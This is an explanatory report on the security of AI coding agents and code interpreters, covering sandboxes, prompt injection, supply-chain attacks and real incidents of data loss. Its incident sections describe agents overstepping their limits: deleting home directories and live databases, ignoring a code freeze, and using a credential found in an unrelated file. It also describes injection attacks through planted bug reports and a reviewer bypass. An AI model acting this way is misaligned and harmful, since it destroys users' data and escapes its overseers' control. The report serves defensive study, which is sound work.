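Claude.ai's hosted interpreter uses gVisor, which adds a layer between a container and the server's operating system. Anthropic mainly wants to protect its own infrastructure there and isolate customers from one another. The company spent most of its preparation on conventional security work, such as network settings and logins between internal services. It reviewed the parts it had built itself most closely, because gVisor had already withstood years of attacks.

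A company that embeds an interpreter in its own product takes on the same job, often with less experience. *Generative AI Models* (2024) gives the example of a website that solves mathematical problems by having a model write code and then running it. A visitor could phrase a "problem" so that the model writes code to encrypt the site's database or reveal its contents. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models, had this type of flaw in LLMMathChain, a mathematics feature that executed code from the model. A vulnerability database listed the flaw in 2023.

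In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) looked for more cases like this. They collected 2,888 known vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components, and five researchers worked out by hand how an attack on each would proceed. Only 41 required a language model to do something as part of the attack. The largest group of these, 20 in all, involved running code or expressions that the model had generated.

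Most security holes in AI software have nothing to do with what a model writes, but the ones that do are often serious. Of the 41 in the sample, 21 had the highest severity rating, "critical". The sample comes from projects covered by a bug-bounty programme, which pays people to find flaws, so it may not represent the private applications companies build for themselves.

One of the 41 was in Langroid, another toolkit. Its document-search agent had the model write a query plan, in which one field could contain a calculation. Langroid passed that field to a data-analysis library, which evaluated it as an expression, and an attacker could use this to run commands on the host. A programmer using the feature might not have realised that it ran any of the model's output.

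Ma and colleagues also had AI agents try to repair the flaws. Many of the failed patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. This is understandable when a feature exists to run generated code, because blocking the code also breaks the feature.

Commercial products can have the same weaknesses. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report two tests their IBM Research team ran in 2025 on unnamed proprietary agents. One was a platform on which customers could build chatbots, and its tools included a Python interpreter. The testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the machine running it. The model identified the code as potentially unsafe, but wrote and ran it anyway.

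The code ran in a container that did little to confine it. The container allowed unrestricted connections to the internet and held certificates and details of internal services. Data also persisted between sessions, so one customer might have been able to read data left by another. A separate feature let customers run their own Python code without involving the model, so the problem would have remained even if the model had always refused. The designers had treated the platform as a place for experiments and assumed that customers would add safeguards before putting anything into use.

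The other product was an assistant that repairs bugs in projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site. It could run only commands from an approved list, but the testers found that some of those commands could start other programs. Through these they reached cloud storage containing copies of other projects that used the assistant. The company's monitoring didn't flag any of this because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

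The two tests show that running code in a container may provide very little protection unless someone has also limited what the container can reach. They are too few to show how common such failures are.

A local interpreter exposes the user's own files and keys instead of a company's. The Langroid flaw, for instance, would have exposed those of anyone running the toolkit on a laptop. Developers of such programs can isolate the code they run, and Del Rosario and colleagues point out that AutoGen, another toolkit, has built-in support for running code in Docker containers. But some popular local programs, including the best-known personal agent, leave isolation off by default.

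### Personal agents that are always on

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs continuously on its owner's computer. The owner, who may be away from the computer, can send it a request from a phone through a chat app such as Telegram, and it can then run commands, control the browser or send email from that computer. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) stresses that an ordinary sentence in a chat can become an operation on the computer's files or command line.

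OpenClaw also changes as it works by updating files that it loads at the start of every session. According to *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), these files contain long-term memories, behaviour settings and a growing library of executable skills. OpenClaw can also create scheduled tasks. In a demonstration in *ClawKeeper* (2026), which presents a security add-on, the agent set up a daily inspection of its own system that needed no human involvement. The same scheduling feature could run a harmful task every day.

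Eykholt and colleagues examined the February 2026 version of OpenClaw's code. The program offers Docker sandboxes, but its main session runs outside them by default. It can also modify its own code and settings, so an attacker who gained control of a session could in theory make it switch off its protections. On a computer that doesn't ask for a password before administrator commands, a hijacked session could change the users' passwords. Eykholt and colleagues believe these risks come from letting a program act as the user, so no single bug fix will remove them.

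OpenClaw's maintainers published 602 advisories between January 31 and May 15, or nearly six a day. For their 2026 audit, Zhang and colleagues excluded 130 because the team couldn't find the code change that fixed the problem, and another 26 because the affected files weren't in a language its tools could scan. Of the 446 left, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity. The most common type, with 77 cases, was a failure to check properly whether someone was allowed to do something. Another 31 let a file path lead outside its intended folder, and 30 let an attacker insert commands.

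The researchers wanted to know whether automatic scanners could find such flaws. They used the 229 advisories from before April 1 to write search rules for code specific to agents, such as the parts that load skills or check permissions. They then tested the rules on the 217 later ones, which they hadn't looked at while writing the rules.

| Scanner | Later flaws found with standard rules | With the added agent rules |
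|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The scoring was generous, since a warning anywhere in a file that the maintainers later changed counted as finding the flaw. The rules also raised many false alarms. On OpenClaw's current code, each scanner produced around 3,500 warnings. The team checked 25 from each and judged that three from each, or 12%, matched the weakness the rule described. Even those six were not necessarily exploitable.

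The number of advisories is a poor measure of how dangerous OpenClaw is compared with other agents. OpenClaw is a popular open-source project, so many people look for flaws in it, and its maintainers published what they found. A closed product may have just as many flaws that nobody outside the company knows about. Zhang and colleagues expect their categories to apply to similar agents but tested only OpenClaw.

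### Code that runs after the session ends

Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it leaves on the machine rather than its closing message to the user. Some of that code first runs days or months later. This delayed execution gets around most of the safeguards in the loop. The reviewer may have approved the edit without anyone running the code, and any sandbox applied only during the session.

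Tests are meant to catch problems before then, but they only catch what they check for. Ark failed two of Valente's ten tasks, and the project's visible tests passed in both cases. In one, Ark renamed a function but missed a file that still used the old name, and Valente's additional hidden tests crashed while loading the code. Most real projects have no hidden tests, so the first person to notice the problem might be a colleague who opens that part of the program, or a customer when the server fails.

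A server may also give the code more power than it had on the laptop. Build servers, which assemble and test software automatically, run whatever is in the project and often hold the keys for publishing it. In their analysis of the GitHub assistant, Eykholt and colleagues note that a patch could be harmless in the project it was written for but contain a weakness that appears only when other software uses that project. Such a weakness could affect people who have never used an AI agent.

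Code saved in settings can also run later. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed session with write access to certain configuration files can save a hook or a tool server that runs outside the sandbox the next time the user starts Claude Code. In December 2025 the company described a safeguard that requires the user to review direct edits to hook settings before they take effect. It still advises users to block writes to those files and, after an agent has worked unattended, to check every location the agent could change. A user who reviews only the edited program code could miss a changed setting that runs code later.

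Harm can occur without an attacker. Suppose the user with the full disk asks the agent to stop it from filling up again. The agent writes a short script that deletes any folder with "export" in its name after 90 days, and schedules it to run on Sunday nights. The user reads the script and approves it, and for months it deletes only junk. Then the user copies the family photographs off an old phone, whose software saves them in a folder called "photo_export". Three months later the script deletes them. The script runs without contacting the model, so the provider receives no request that it could refuse, and the agent's permission prompt doesn't appear.

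## Destructive mistakes with no attacker involved

Many people have lost files much as the user in the disk-cleaning example did. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, checked public reports about AI agents and found 72 cases of harm outside tests and demonstrations. No attacker was involved in 62 of them. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases.

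Most of these accidents have one of four causes, or often a mix of them. The command may have the wrong path, so it acts on a different location from the one intended. It may have the wrong scope, which means the location is right but holds more, or has more people depending on it, than the model assumed. The agent may use a credential it came across, or the model may misunderstand the user's instruction.

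### Wrong paths

A path is text that names a place on a disk. The shell and the operating system can interpret that text differently from the model.

In September 2026 a developer had Claude Code repair software for analysing old stock-options data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that most of the work went well. But while rebuilding a test environment, the agent came across junctions, which are Windows links that make a folder appear in a second place. It treated them as ordinary folders and deleted the live files they led to. It deleted about 48,000 files in "just over 100 seconds" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*) and wrecked the project's Git repository, which held earlier versions of the files.

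In August, Claude Opus 5 deleted a user's entire profile folder during a backup the user had requested. Windows writes the folder's location as "C:\Users\name", but Unix-style shells on Windows write it as "/c/Users/name". According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the model apparently mistook the folder at the second path for a misplaced copy of the backup and deleted it.

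*Bad news* (Guillemot, 2026) describes another case from August. Agents kept filling a development machine with temporary files, so Guillemot asked Claude Fable for a script to clean up after them. He found the first version too complicated, and Fable began an unrequested review of its own design. The review triggered Anthropic's safety classifier twice, and the session dropped to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8.

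Opus 4.8 noticed that a link inside the temporary folder could cause the clean-up script to delete files elsewhere. It wrote a new delete script that was supposed to reject any path outside the temporary folder. To test that check, it ran the script on Guillemot's home directory, which holds a user's own files. The script deleted the home directory, and the only thing it couldn't delete was the temporary folder. Much of the work survived on GitHub, and Codex recovered more from fragments on the disk.

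Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the deletion to a variable collision, which usually means that two parts of a program used the same name for different values. It also suggests that the switch to Opus 4.8 may have contributed, but this is a guess, since Fable might have run the same test. Testing on a dummy folder would have exposed the fault harmlessly.

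The cause is less certain in GitHub issue 10077, which Mike Wolak filed against Claude Code in October 2025. According to Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents and so has an interest in such stories, a deletion command started at the root of the file system. The log filled with "Permission denied" messages because the account's permissions protected the operating system's folders, which can be reinstalled, but every file that belonged to the user was gone.

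Wolak had not turned off permission prompts. According to Docker, Claude Code's checks failed to detect what the command would expand to before he approved it. Yurukusa's *Claude Code Deleted a User's Entire Home Directory* describes the same issue as a repository clean-up with no confirmation dialog. That sounds more like a separate accident in December 2025, so Yurukusa may have merged the two.

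In the December case, Claude Code wrote a command to delete three project folders and added "~/" at the end, which the shell expands to the home directory. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's own diagnosis, made after it read the log. Docker describes a similar case from November, in which an agent had created a folder named "~" and then deleted the home directory while trying to remove that folder.

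Other companies' agents make the same mistakes:

- **Codex.** Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of deletions by GPT-5.6. The model tried to point HOME, the variable that stores the home directory's location, at a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This mostly happened in full access mode, with neither a sandbox nor an automatic reviewer.
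- **Cursor.** The author of *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows* reports that misplaced quotation marks turned the deletion of one folder into a deletion from the top of the D: drive.
- **Antigravity.** A user of Google's coding tool reports in *CRITICAL BUG* that it misread a project path and wiped the C: drive. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites another report, in which Antigravity erased a D: drive while clearing a project's cache.

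### Wrong scope

In early 2026, Nick Davidov, the founder of a venture capital firm, asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. He gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. Docker reports that Cowork deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs, at least 15,000 files, and bypassed the Trash. Davidov recovered them because iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days.

A reasonable step can also do damage in the wrong folder. In *Agent ran destructive delete script on dev vault without warning*, a Cursor user asked for a release package, and the agent wrote a script that emptied the output folder before copying in the new files. The default output folder was the live one. The script deleted personal files that Git had been set to ignore, so downloading the project again didn't restore them.

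In the best-known case, Replit's coding agent deleted SaaStr's live database during a code freeze in July 2025. The user had told it many times to change nothing without permission. According to the report that Wang and colleagues used, the deletion happened because the development work and the live site shared a database. To test this explanation, they built a small replica with a code freeze, a bug to fix, and tests that recreated a table in the live database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions. The records survived all 15 sessions of a control version whose tests used a temporary database. A careful programmer would run the tests after fixing a bug, so the setup was enough to cause the loss without any recklessness.

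An out-of-date record of what belongs to a project can have the same effect. In February 2026, an agent moving DataTalks.Club's systems ran a command to delete everything listed in such a record, which removed the live database and its automatic snapshots (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026, *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*). Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later from an internal snapshot.

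### A credential the agent found

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's live database, which was hosted by a company called Railway. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to April 24.

Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes one such mistake in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data. A single request deleted the volume in nine seconds, along with the live data and backups stored on it.

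Although the token was on the user's own machine, the damage was on Railway's servers. It then affected the rental firms, whose customers arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars for which there were no booking records.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the main events but differs from Crane's on two points. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all. Abdelwahab lists narrower types that already existed, but concedes that the token-creation process made it too easy to pick the broadest. Crane also posted while PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, before Railway restored everything. Railway keeps disaster backups off-site, and the deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable.

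The "confession" in Crane's title is the agent's answer when he asked why it had deleted the volume. The agent said it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, which is a plausible cause. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises readers to treat such details skeptically because some of them come from the chatbot. That is sensible, since a model can write a convincing explanation for its actions whether or not the explanation is true.

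### Misread instructions

Users often ask agents to "clean" something, which can mean several things. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a Codex user who had wanted to stop Git from tracking generated files blamed the loss of a folder on a prompt that used the word repeatedly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of file accidents so far, describes agents that deleted files when users had asked to archive or rename them.

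Coding agents can interpret even a clear task in different ways. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested four agents on the same tidy-up request, and three of them destroyed an old settings file. Each left a different set of files intact, so a user's experience with one agent is a poor guide to how another will behave.

An agent can also lose an instruction when a session gets long and the client summarises the earlier part to save space. Wang and colleagues describe an OpenClaw user who had told the agent only to suggest emails for deletion. The summary dropped that instruction, and the agent deleted more than 200 emails. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 28 involved instructions lost this way, and 38 involved the model ignoring instructions it still had. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow one that the client had stopped sending.

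### What would have stopped them

| Cause | Permission prompt | Sandbox | Backup | Narrower credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong path | Sometimes, if the command shows the real target | Usually, if the lost files are outside the allowed folders | Yes, if stored out of reach | No, for local files |
| Wrong scope | Only if the user knows what the target contains | Rarely, because the task often needs access to the target | Yes, if stored out of reach | Often, for databases and cloud services |
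| Found credential | Probably, because the task didn't call for a deletion | Only if it hides the credential or blocks the connection | Yes, if stored out of reach | Yes |
| Misread instruction | Often, if the user reads the command | Only for files outside the allowed folders | Yes, if stored out of reach | Rarely |

In the backup case from August, a confirmation prompt would have shown a command to delete the user's own profile folder, which many people would recognise. In the Replit replica, it would have shown only a command to run the tests. Wang and colleagues found that agents caused no harm when a simulated user had to confirm their actions. But the simulated user approved only actions the task called for, and real users are less reliable.

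Warning the model can also help. Wang and colleagues added a note after each command's output that named the hazard, for example that the tests would wipe the live database. With this warning, harm fell to 2% of sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while a note of the same length that left out the hazard had little effect. But someone has to know about the hazard before they can write the warning.

In 42% of the harmful cases that Zhong and colleagues studied, the damage reached beyond the project folder. A sandbox that allows changes only inside that folder could have prevented some of this damage, but it would not have helped in the other cases, where the damage stayed inside the folder.

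A backup works against all four causes, but only if the agent can't reach it. The agent could reach both the damaged Git repository and PocketOS's volume backups. Kaya and colleagues note that in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases, the data was recovered from a layer the agent couldn't reach. They also scripted 22 typical mistakes and ran them against four database systems. The minimum backup each vendor recommends restored every tracked record that was lost.

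Recovery is less likely without a backup. In Zhong and colleagues' study, 40% of the reports with a known outcome describe losses that were at least partly permanent. Recovery software often fails on modern solid-state drives, which may erase deleted blocks within minutes. The CyberSec Guru reports a case at the Mythic Society in which recovery tools could list the lost files' names but found only zeros where their contents had been. The agent had detected that its deletion was going wrong and tried to stop it, but a safety classifier reportedly blocked the attempt.

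Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes.

A narrower credential would have saved PocketOS's database, provided the agent didn't find a broader one. Kaya and colleagues tested small open-weight models under restricted database accounts, with an administrator's password planted in a table. Agents found and used the password in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a request. The overall rate is low because few agents came across the password, but one model, Qwen3.5-9B, used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it. Restricting an agent's account can push it to look for another, so the owner also has to remove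 any stray passwords and keys.

### Why no accident rate follows

Most of these reports come from the person who lost the data, often soon after the event. Wang and colleagues compared 253 incident records with the most detailed source available and corrected 76 of them, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name. The sources contradicted two more. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

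Some users can't tell why their files were deleted. *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS* asks whether the cause was the agent or a fault in the operating system. In *Gemini CLI Bug Report*, a user complains that Google's coding agent deleted a folder called "Claude-code-experiments" without permission, and finds it suspicious that the folder's name included a competitor's product. One deletion isn't enough to establish that the name was the reason, and an agent might treat any folder of experiments as disposable.

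Systematic collections of reports are more useful for sorting causes than for measuring risk. Zhong and colleagues gathered their 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026, 205 of them from GitHub. Only 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest are demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports, Codex for 61, Cursor for 37, Gemini for 32 and Copilot for 28. This order may reflect how many people use each product and how easily they can report problems publicly, more than how dangerous the product is.

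Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, list 487 events, including 92 failures without an attacker, of which 87 did real harm. They state that the registry can't be used to calculate failure rates because it has no count of how often people use agents. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined more than 3,800 bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI and found that a quarter affected how commands ran, though that includes commands that failed to run.

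Reports of data loss can't establish how often it happens, because the number of sessions that ended without harm is missing. In *Opus 4.7 Data Loss Crisis*, yurukusa (2026) counted more than 20 such reports in the three days after Claude Code changed its default model, and called this the worst pace in the product's history. The pace could reflect a more dangerous model, heavier use, or more people looking for faults in a new release.

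Laboratory studies do have denominators, but they measure something else. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management runs. In Wang and colleagues' replicas of accidents without an attacker, five models caused harm in 20% to 31% of sessions. Every one of those sessions contained a hazard that had already caught an agent. The accident rate in ordinary use is roughly the share of sessions that contain such a hazard, multiplied by the chance that the agent then causes harm:

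P(harm) = P(hazard) × P(harm | hazard)

Only the second factor has been measured. If one session in a thousand contained a comparable hazard, between one in 5,000 and one in 3,200 sessions would end in harm. If one in a million did, the rate would be a thousand times lower. The published reports contain no evidence for choosing between these assumptions. Providers could narrow the range because they see the sessions. The section on approving commands discusses a comparison of flagged sessions that Anthropic has published.

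### Careless users or unsafe defaults

Many programmers blame the users. In tamnd's discussion *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, one commenter wrote that Claude Code's option to skip permission prompts "does exactly what it says". Reddit users criticised the developer who lost 48,000 files for having no remote backup. Someone replying in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* argued that customers should be fine if they don't leave a key to their live systems in a random file.

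This is partly true. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, and OpenAI, in explaining the Codex deletions, also pointed to users who had switched protections off. Crane had no recent backup outside Railway.

But the products arguably encourage these choices. An agent can ask for approval hundreds of times in one session, and users who can't judge the commands have good reason to stop reading them. Zhong and colleagues compared six popular clients. Three had a sandbox that was off by default, one had no sandbox, and the other two offered to rerun blocked commands outside the sandbox. Wolak lost his files even though his approval prompts were on.

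Zhong and colleagues found that the client contributed to 218 reports, the model to 168 and the user to 105, with many reports falling into more than one category. These figures may understate the users' share, because people who report an accident have little reason to stress their own part in it. Legal liability is a separate matter, but defaults probably matter more for prevention than the user's part does, since a company can change them for everyone at once. Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, while its programming interface, which the agent used, deleted immediately. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the delay to that interface, which also protects customers who leave a key in the wrong file.

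## Hijacked agents and poisoned software packages

A coding agent runs commands with the user's privileges, so an attacker who can influence the agent can do damage on the user's machine. The attacker can plant instructions in something the agent will read, which is called prompt injection, or tamper with software that the agent or its user installs. Willison, a programmer who follows these cases closely, worries more about prompt injection than about accidental deletion. But most of the large incidents reported so far involved tampered software, and the AI's role in them ranged from central to almost none.

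### How planted text becomes a command

A language model receives the user's request and whatever the agent has read as one sequence of text. Labels mark where each part came from, and providers train their models to follow the user's instructions over a stranger's. The training usually works, but nothing enforces that priority the way an operating system enforces file permissions. Many databases let a programmer send a query separately from its data, so that the data never runs as a command, but language models have no comparable mechanism.

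Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix the oldest bug on a project's public list. The agent fetches the bug report, in which a stranger has written a believable description of the bug, followed by a set-up step that installs a certain package. The agent installs it, and the package's install script can now read almost anything the programmer can.

Installing packages is a normal part of fixing bugs, so an install command might not look odd at a permission prompt. It wouldn't look odd in the logs later either. Anthropic warns that after planted text leads an agent to send data out, the logs contain only a successful, authorised request.

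Vetting the agent's tools helps only partly. A connector to GitHub can pass a malware check and still load a poisoned project description, because the check covers the connector's code, not the text it fetches. If the planted text gets into the agent's long-term memory, the agent loads it again in every new session. Some agents have a second model read untrusted material and report back. This is safer if the report contains only structured facts, but it can increase the risk if the main agent trusts the report more than the original text.

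In Anthropic's February exercise, Claude sent an employee's cloud keys to an outside address, following instructions that came through the employee rather than a file. Staff later shared the prompt that had worked on the company's internal Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's own agents read Slack, so the company added a marker to the thread that would show if one of them picked up the prompt.

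### A demonstration with fake error reports

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack the company carried out through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Sentry accepts reports from anyone who has a site's reporting key, which is public by design. Programmers can connect an agent to Sentry through a tool server and ask it to fix the latest errors. Tenet submitted fake errors with a made-up fix. Agents including Claude Code and Cursor followed it and ran a package chosen by Tenet, which could then access cloud keys and code-hosting passwords.

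Tenet found 2,388 organisations that were vulnerable to the attack, which does not mean they were attacked. In what Tenet calls controlled testing, more than 100 agents acted on the planted errors, at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports an 85% success rate across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, with agents running the code even when instructed to ignore such content.

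Tenet also argues that no security control can detect the attack, because every step is authorised. That may be true of software that looks for suspicious behaviour, but it is too strong as a general claim. A sandbox that blocked unknown network addresses could have stopped the package from downloading, however ordinary the command looked.

### The Nx packages and Amazon Q

On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for building JavaScript software, on the npm registry. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) is the project's own account of the attack. One of Nx's automated checks handled the titles of proposed changes unsafely, so a title could contain commands that the project's build system would run. Through this flaw, the attackers stole the token that Nx used to publish its packages. The flaw resembles prompt injection, since text from a stranger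 ran as instructions, but it did not involve a language model.

A script that ran when the package was installed caused the damage on users' machines. It searched for sensitive data and uploaded what it found to public GitHub repositories. It also tried to use AI tools already on the machine, such as Claude and Gemini. In *s1ngularity*, Kurmi (2025) calls this the first documented case of malware that used AI command-line tools to find and steal data.

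The attackers probably wanted those tools because a coding agent can already read the user's files, and an attacker can tell it in plain English what to look for. But Strumpflohner reports only that the malware tried to use the tools this way, so it is unclear how much of the stolen data they found.

The malicious versions were available for four hours according to Strumpflohner, or just over five according to Kurmi. Nx has about six million installs a week, or roughly 140,000 every four hours at an even pace. Many of those installs would have used an older version, so this figure isn't an estimate of victims. BeyondMachines reports that researchers at the security company Wiz counted over 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 leaked files. The files were in public repositories, so other criminals could have copied them too.

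The fake releases lacked npm's provenance signature, which links a package to the system that built it. The missing signature helped Nx detect the attack, but npm still let people install unsigned packages. Nx has since stopped using long-lived publishing tokens and now requires a person to approve each release.

A month earlier, an attacker added a prompt to Amazon's Q extension, an AI assistant for programmers, directing it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the altered extension in an official release. Amazon said that a syntax error stopped the code from running and that no customer's systems changed. If that is right, the attacker's mistake, rather than any safeguard, protected users.

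### An agent with a shell that read strangers' messages

The clearest example linking prompt injection to users' machines is the February 2026 case of Cline, an open-source coding agent. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the project set up Claude in December 2025 to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and Claude could run shell commands while analysing it. Cline now describes this as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

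The sorting job had no permission to publish software or change Cline's code. But it shared temporary storage with a nightly job that held the publishing keys, so an attacker who took over the sorting job could interfere with the nightly one. Giving the agent narrow permissions wasn't enough, because those permissions didn't cover the storage the two jobs shared.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw on January 1. Cline did nothing until Khan published it on February 9, and then removed the faulty jobs within 30 minutes. It also tried to cancel the exposed npm token but deleted the wrong one, and npm's management page made it look as if no active tokens remained. On February 17 somebody used the exposed token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which stayed available for about eight hours.

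The altered version installed OpenClaw, the personal agent described earlier, and changed nothing else. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* repeats StepSecurity's figure of roughly 4,000 downloads. It also reports that Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

Cline calls the result benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. That seems generous, given OpenClaw's record of security flaws. The intruder could have used the same token to deliver a password stealer. Cline's account establishes that the flaw had exposed the token, but not that the intruder used prompt injection to get it.

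### The altered Claude Code extension

On October 29, 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace offered a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Cursor's *Security notice* says at most 5,000 users were affected. The extension tried to install a backdoor that would let the attacker log in remotely, and it sent the attacker details such as the names of the user, the computer and environment variables.

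The backdoor mostly failed because turning on remote login requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most Macs and Windows machines, and because the attacker's code contained errors. But the extension left the attacker's login key on the machine, along with background scripts that kept running after the user uninstalled the extension, so Cursor told affected users to replace their credentials as well.

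The users had done nothing obviously careless, since they got the extension under its correct name from the usual marketplace. According to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026), automatic updates could have delivered the malicious version, so some users may not have chosen to install anything that day.

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* says that the attack began with an access key Cursor had issued to Fireworks, which provided it with AI services. According to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026), the key opened a store of coding-agent session records, mostly from 2025. Some of these still contained credentials, which the attackers used to enter other Cursor systems. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*,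 quotes Cursor as saying that one stolen credential let the attacker put the altered extension directly into the marketplace's cache.

This case involved AI because agents send the output of their commands to a server, where it may be stored; no model followed a planted instruction. A password that appears briefly in a session can stay in those records for months, on machines the user doesn't know about. Fewer than 0.05% of Cursor's users had records exposed, but a few credentials were enough to reach thousands of other people.

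### Worms and poisoned skills

Some malware now starts through the agent's client. dasTECHNO's *npm-Wurm testmetest* (2026) describes a worm (a self-spreading program) that had hijacked 42 GitHub repositories belonging to 11 owners by late October. It starts through Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor or the code editor VS Code, probably using project files like the hooks and settings described earlier.

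Skills, packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent new abilities, carry a similar risk. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* covers research by Zenity Labs on attackers who copied existing skills and only later added code to steal credentials. A user who inspected one of these skills before then would have found nothing wrong. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, though that count may include repeated installs and copies downloaded before the attackers added the malicious code.

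Ordinary package attacks affect agents too. In August 2026 the security company Aikido found a worm called ChainDrop in more than 1,300 npm packages, including well-known libraries, as TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports. Checking that a package exists helps when a model invents a name, but it doesn't help here because the package is real and the name is correct. An agent that installs packages on its own can run the malicious code before anyone has looked at the new version.

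### Measured success rates

Anthropic reports that prompt-injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt in a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. When attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt them as they went, 5 to 6% succeeded.

In a newer comparison, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, using the versions of the agents available on July 17, 2026, with and without an automatic reviewer.

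With the reviewer on, none of the 720 attempted attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Without a reviewer, the average success rate against the Claude models was 0.09%. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 5.83% of the time with its reviewer on and 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode.

The figures suggest that Codex's reviewer blocked about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but they are much weaker evidence about Claude Code's reviewer. If 0.09% is the average over three models with 720 attempts each, it means two successes in 2,160 attempts, and a drop from two to zero could easily be luck. Nearly all of the protection in this test came from the models themselves.

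The comparison between the companies also needs care, partly because one of them paid for it. Trajectory Labs supplied its own browser connection for both agents, which left out the safeguards in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own browser extensions. The OpenAI model did worse specifically on browser tasks. The models also ran at different effort settings, "max" for GPT-5.6 Sol and "high" for Claude. OpenAI released a new version of Codex's reviewer the week before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% is for a version that OpenAI had already replaced.

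Most importantly, the comparison did not include an attacker who adapts. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the models compared, so no tested model faced attacks designed for it. A real attacker can pick a target and work on it. A few weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger did this. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that Rehberger found an attack that he says works 80% of the time. In a few cases, the reviewer blocked the agent's attempt to stop the harmful code.

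Rehberger's result is consistent with Trajectory Labs' zero in 720. Trajectory Labs measured how a fixed collection of attacks performed on average, while Rehberger looked for one attack that worked. Rehberger's result is closer to what a determined attacker would care about.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

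P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and needs 693 attempts for an even chance. If the attacker instead makes one attempt against each of many users, the expected number of successes is the number of users times the chance of success per attempt, so an attack that reaches 10,000 users would succeed against about ten of them.

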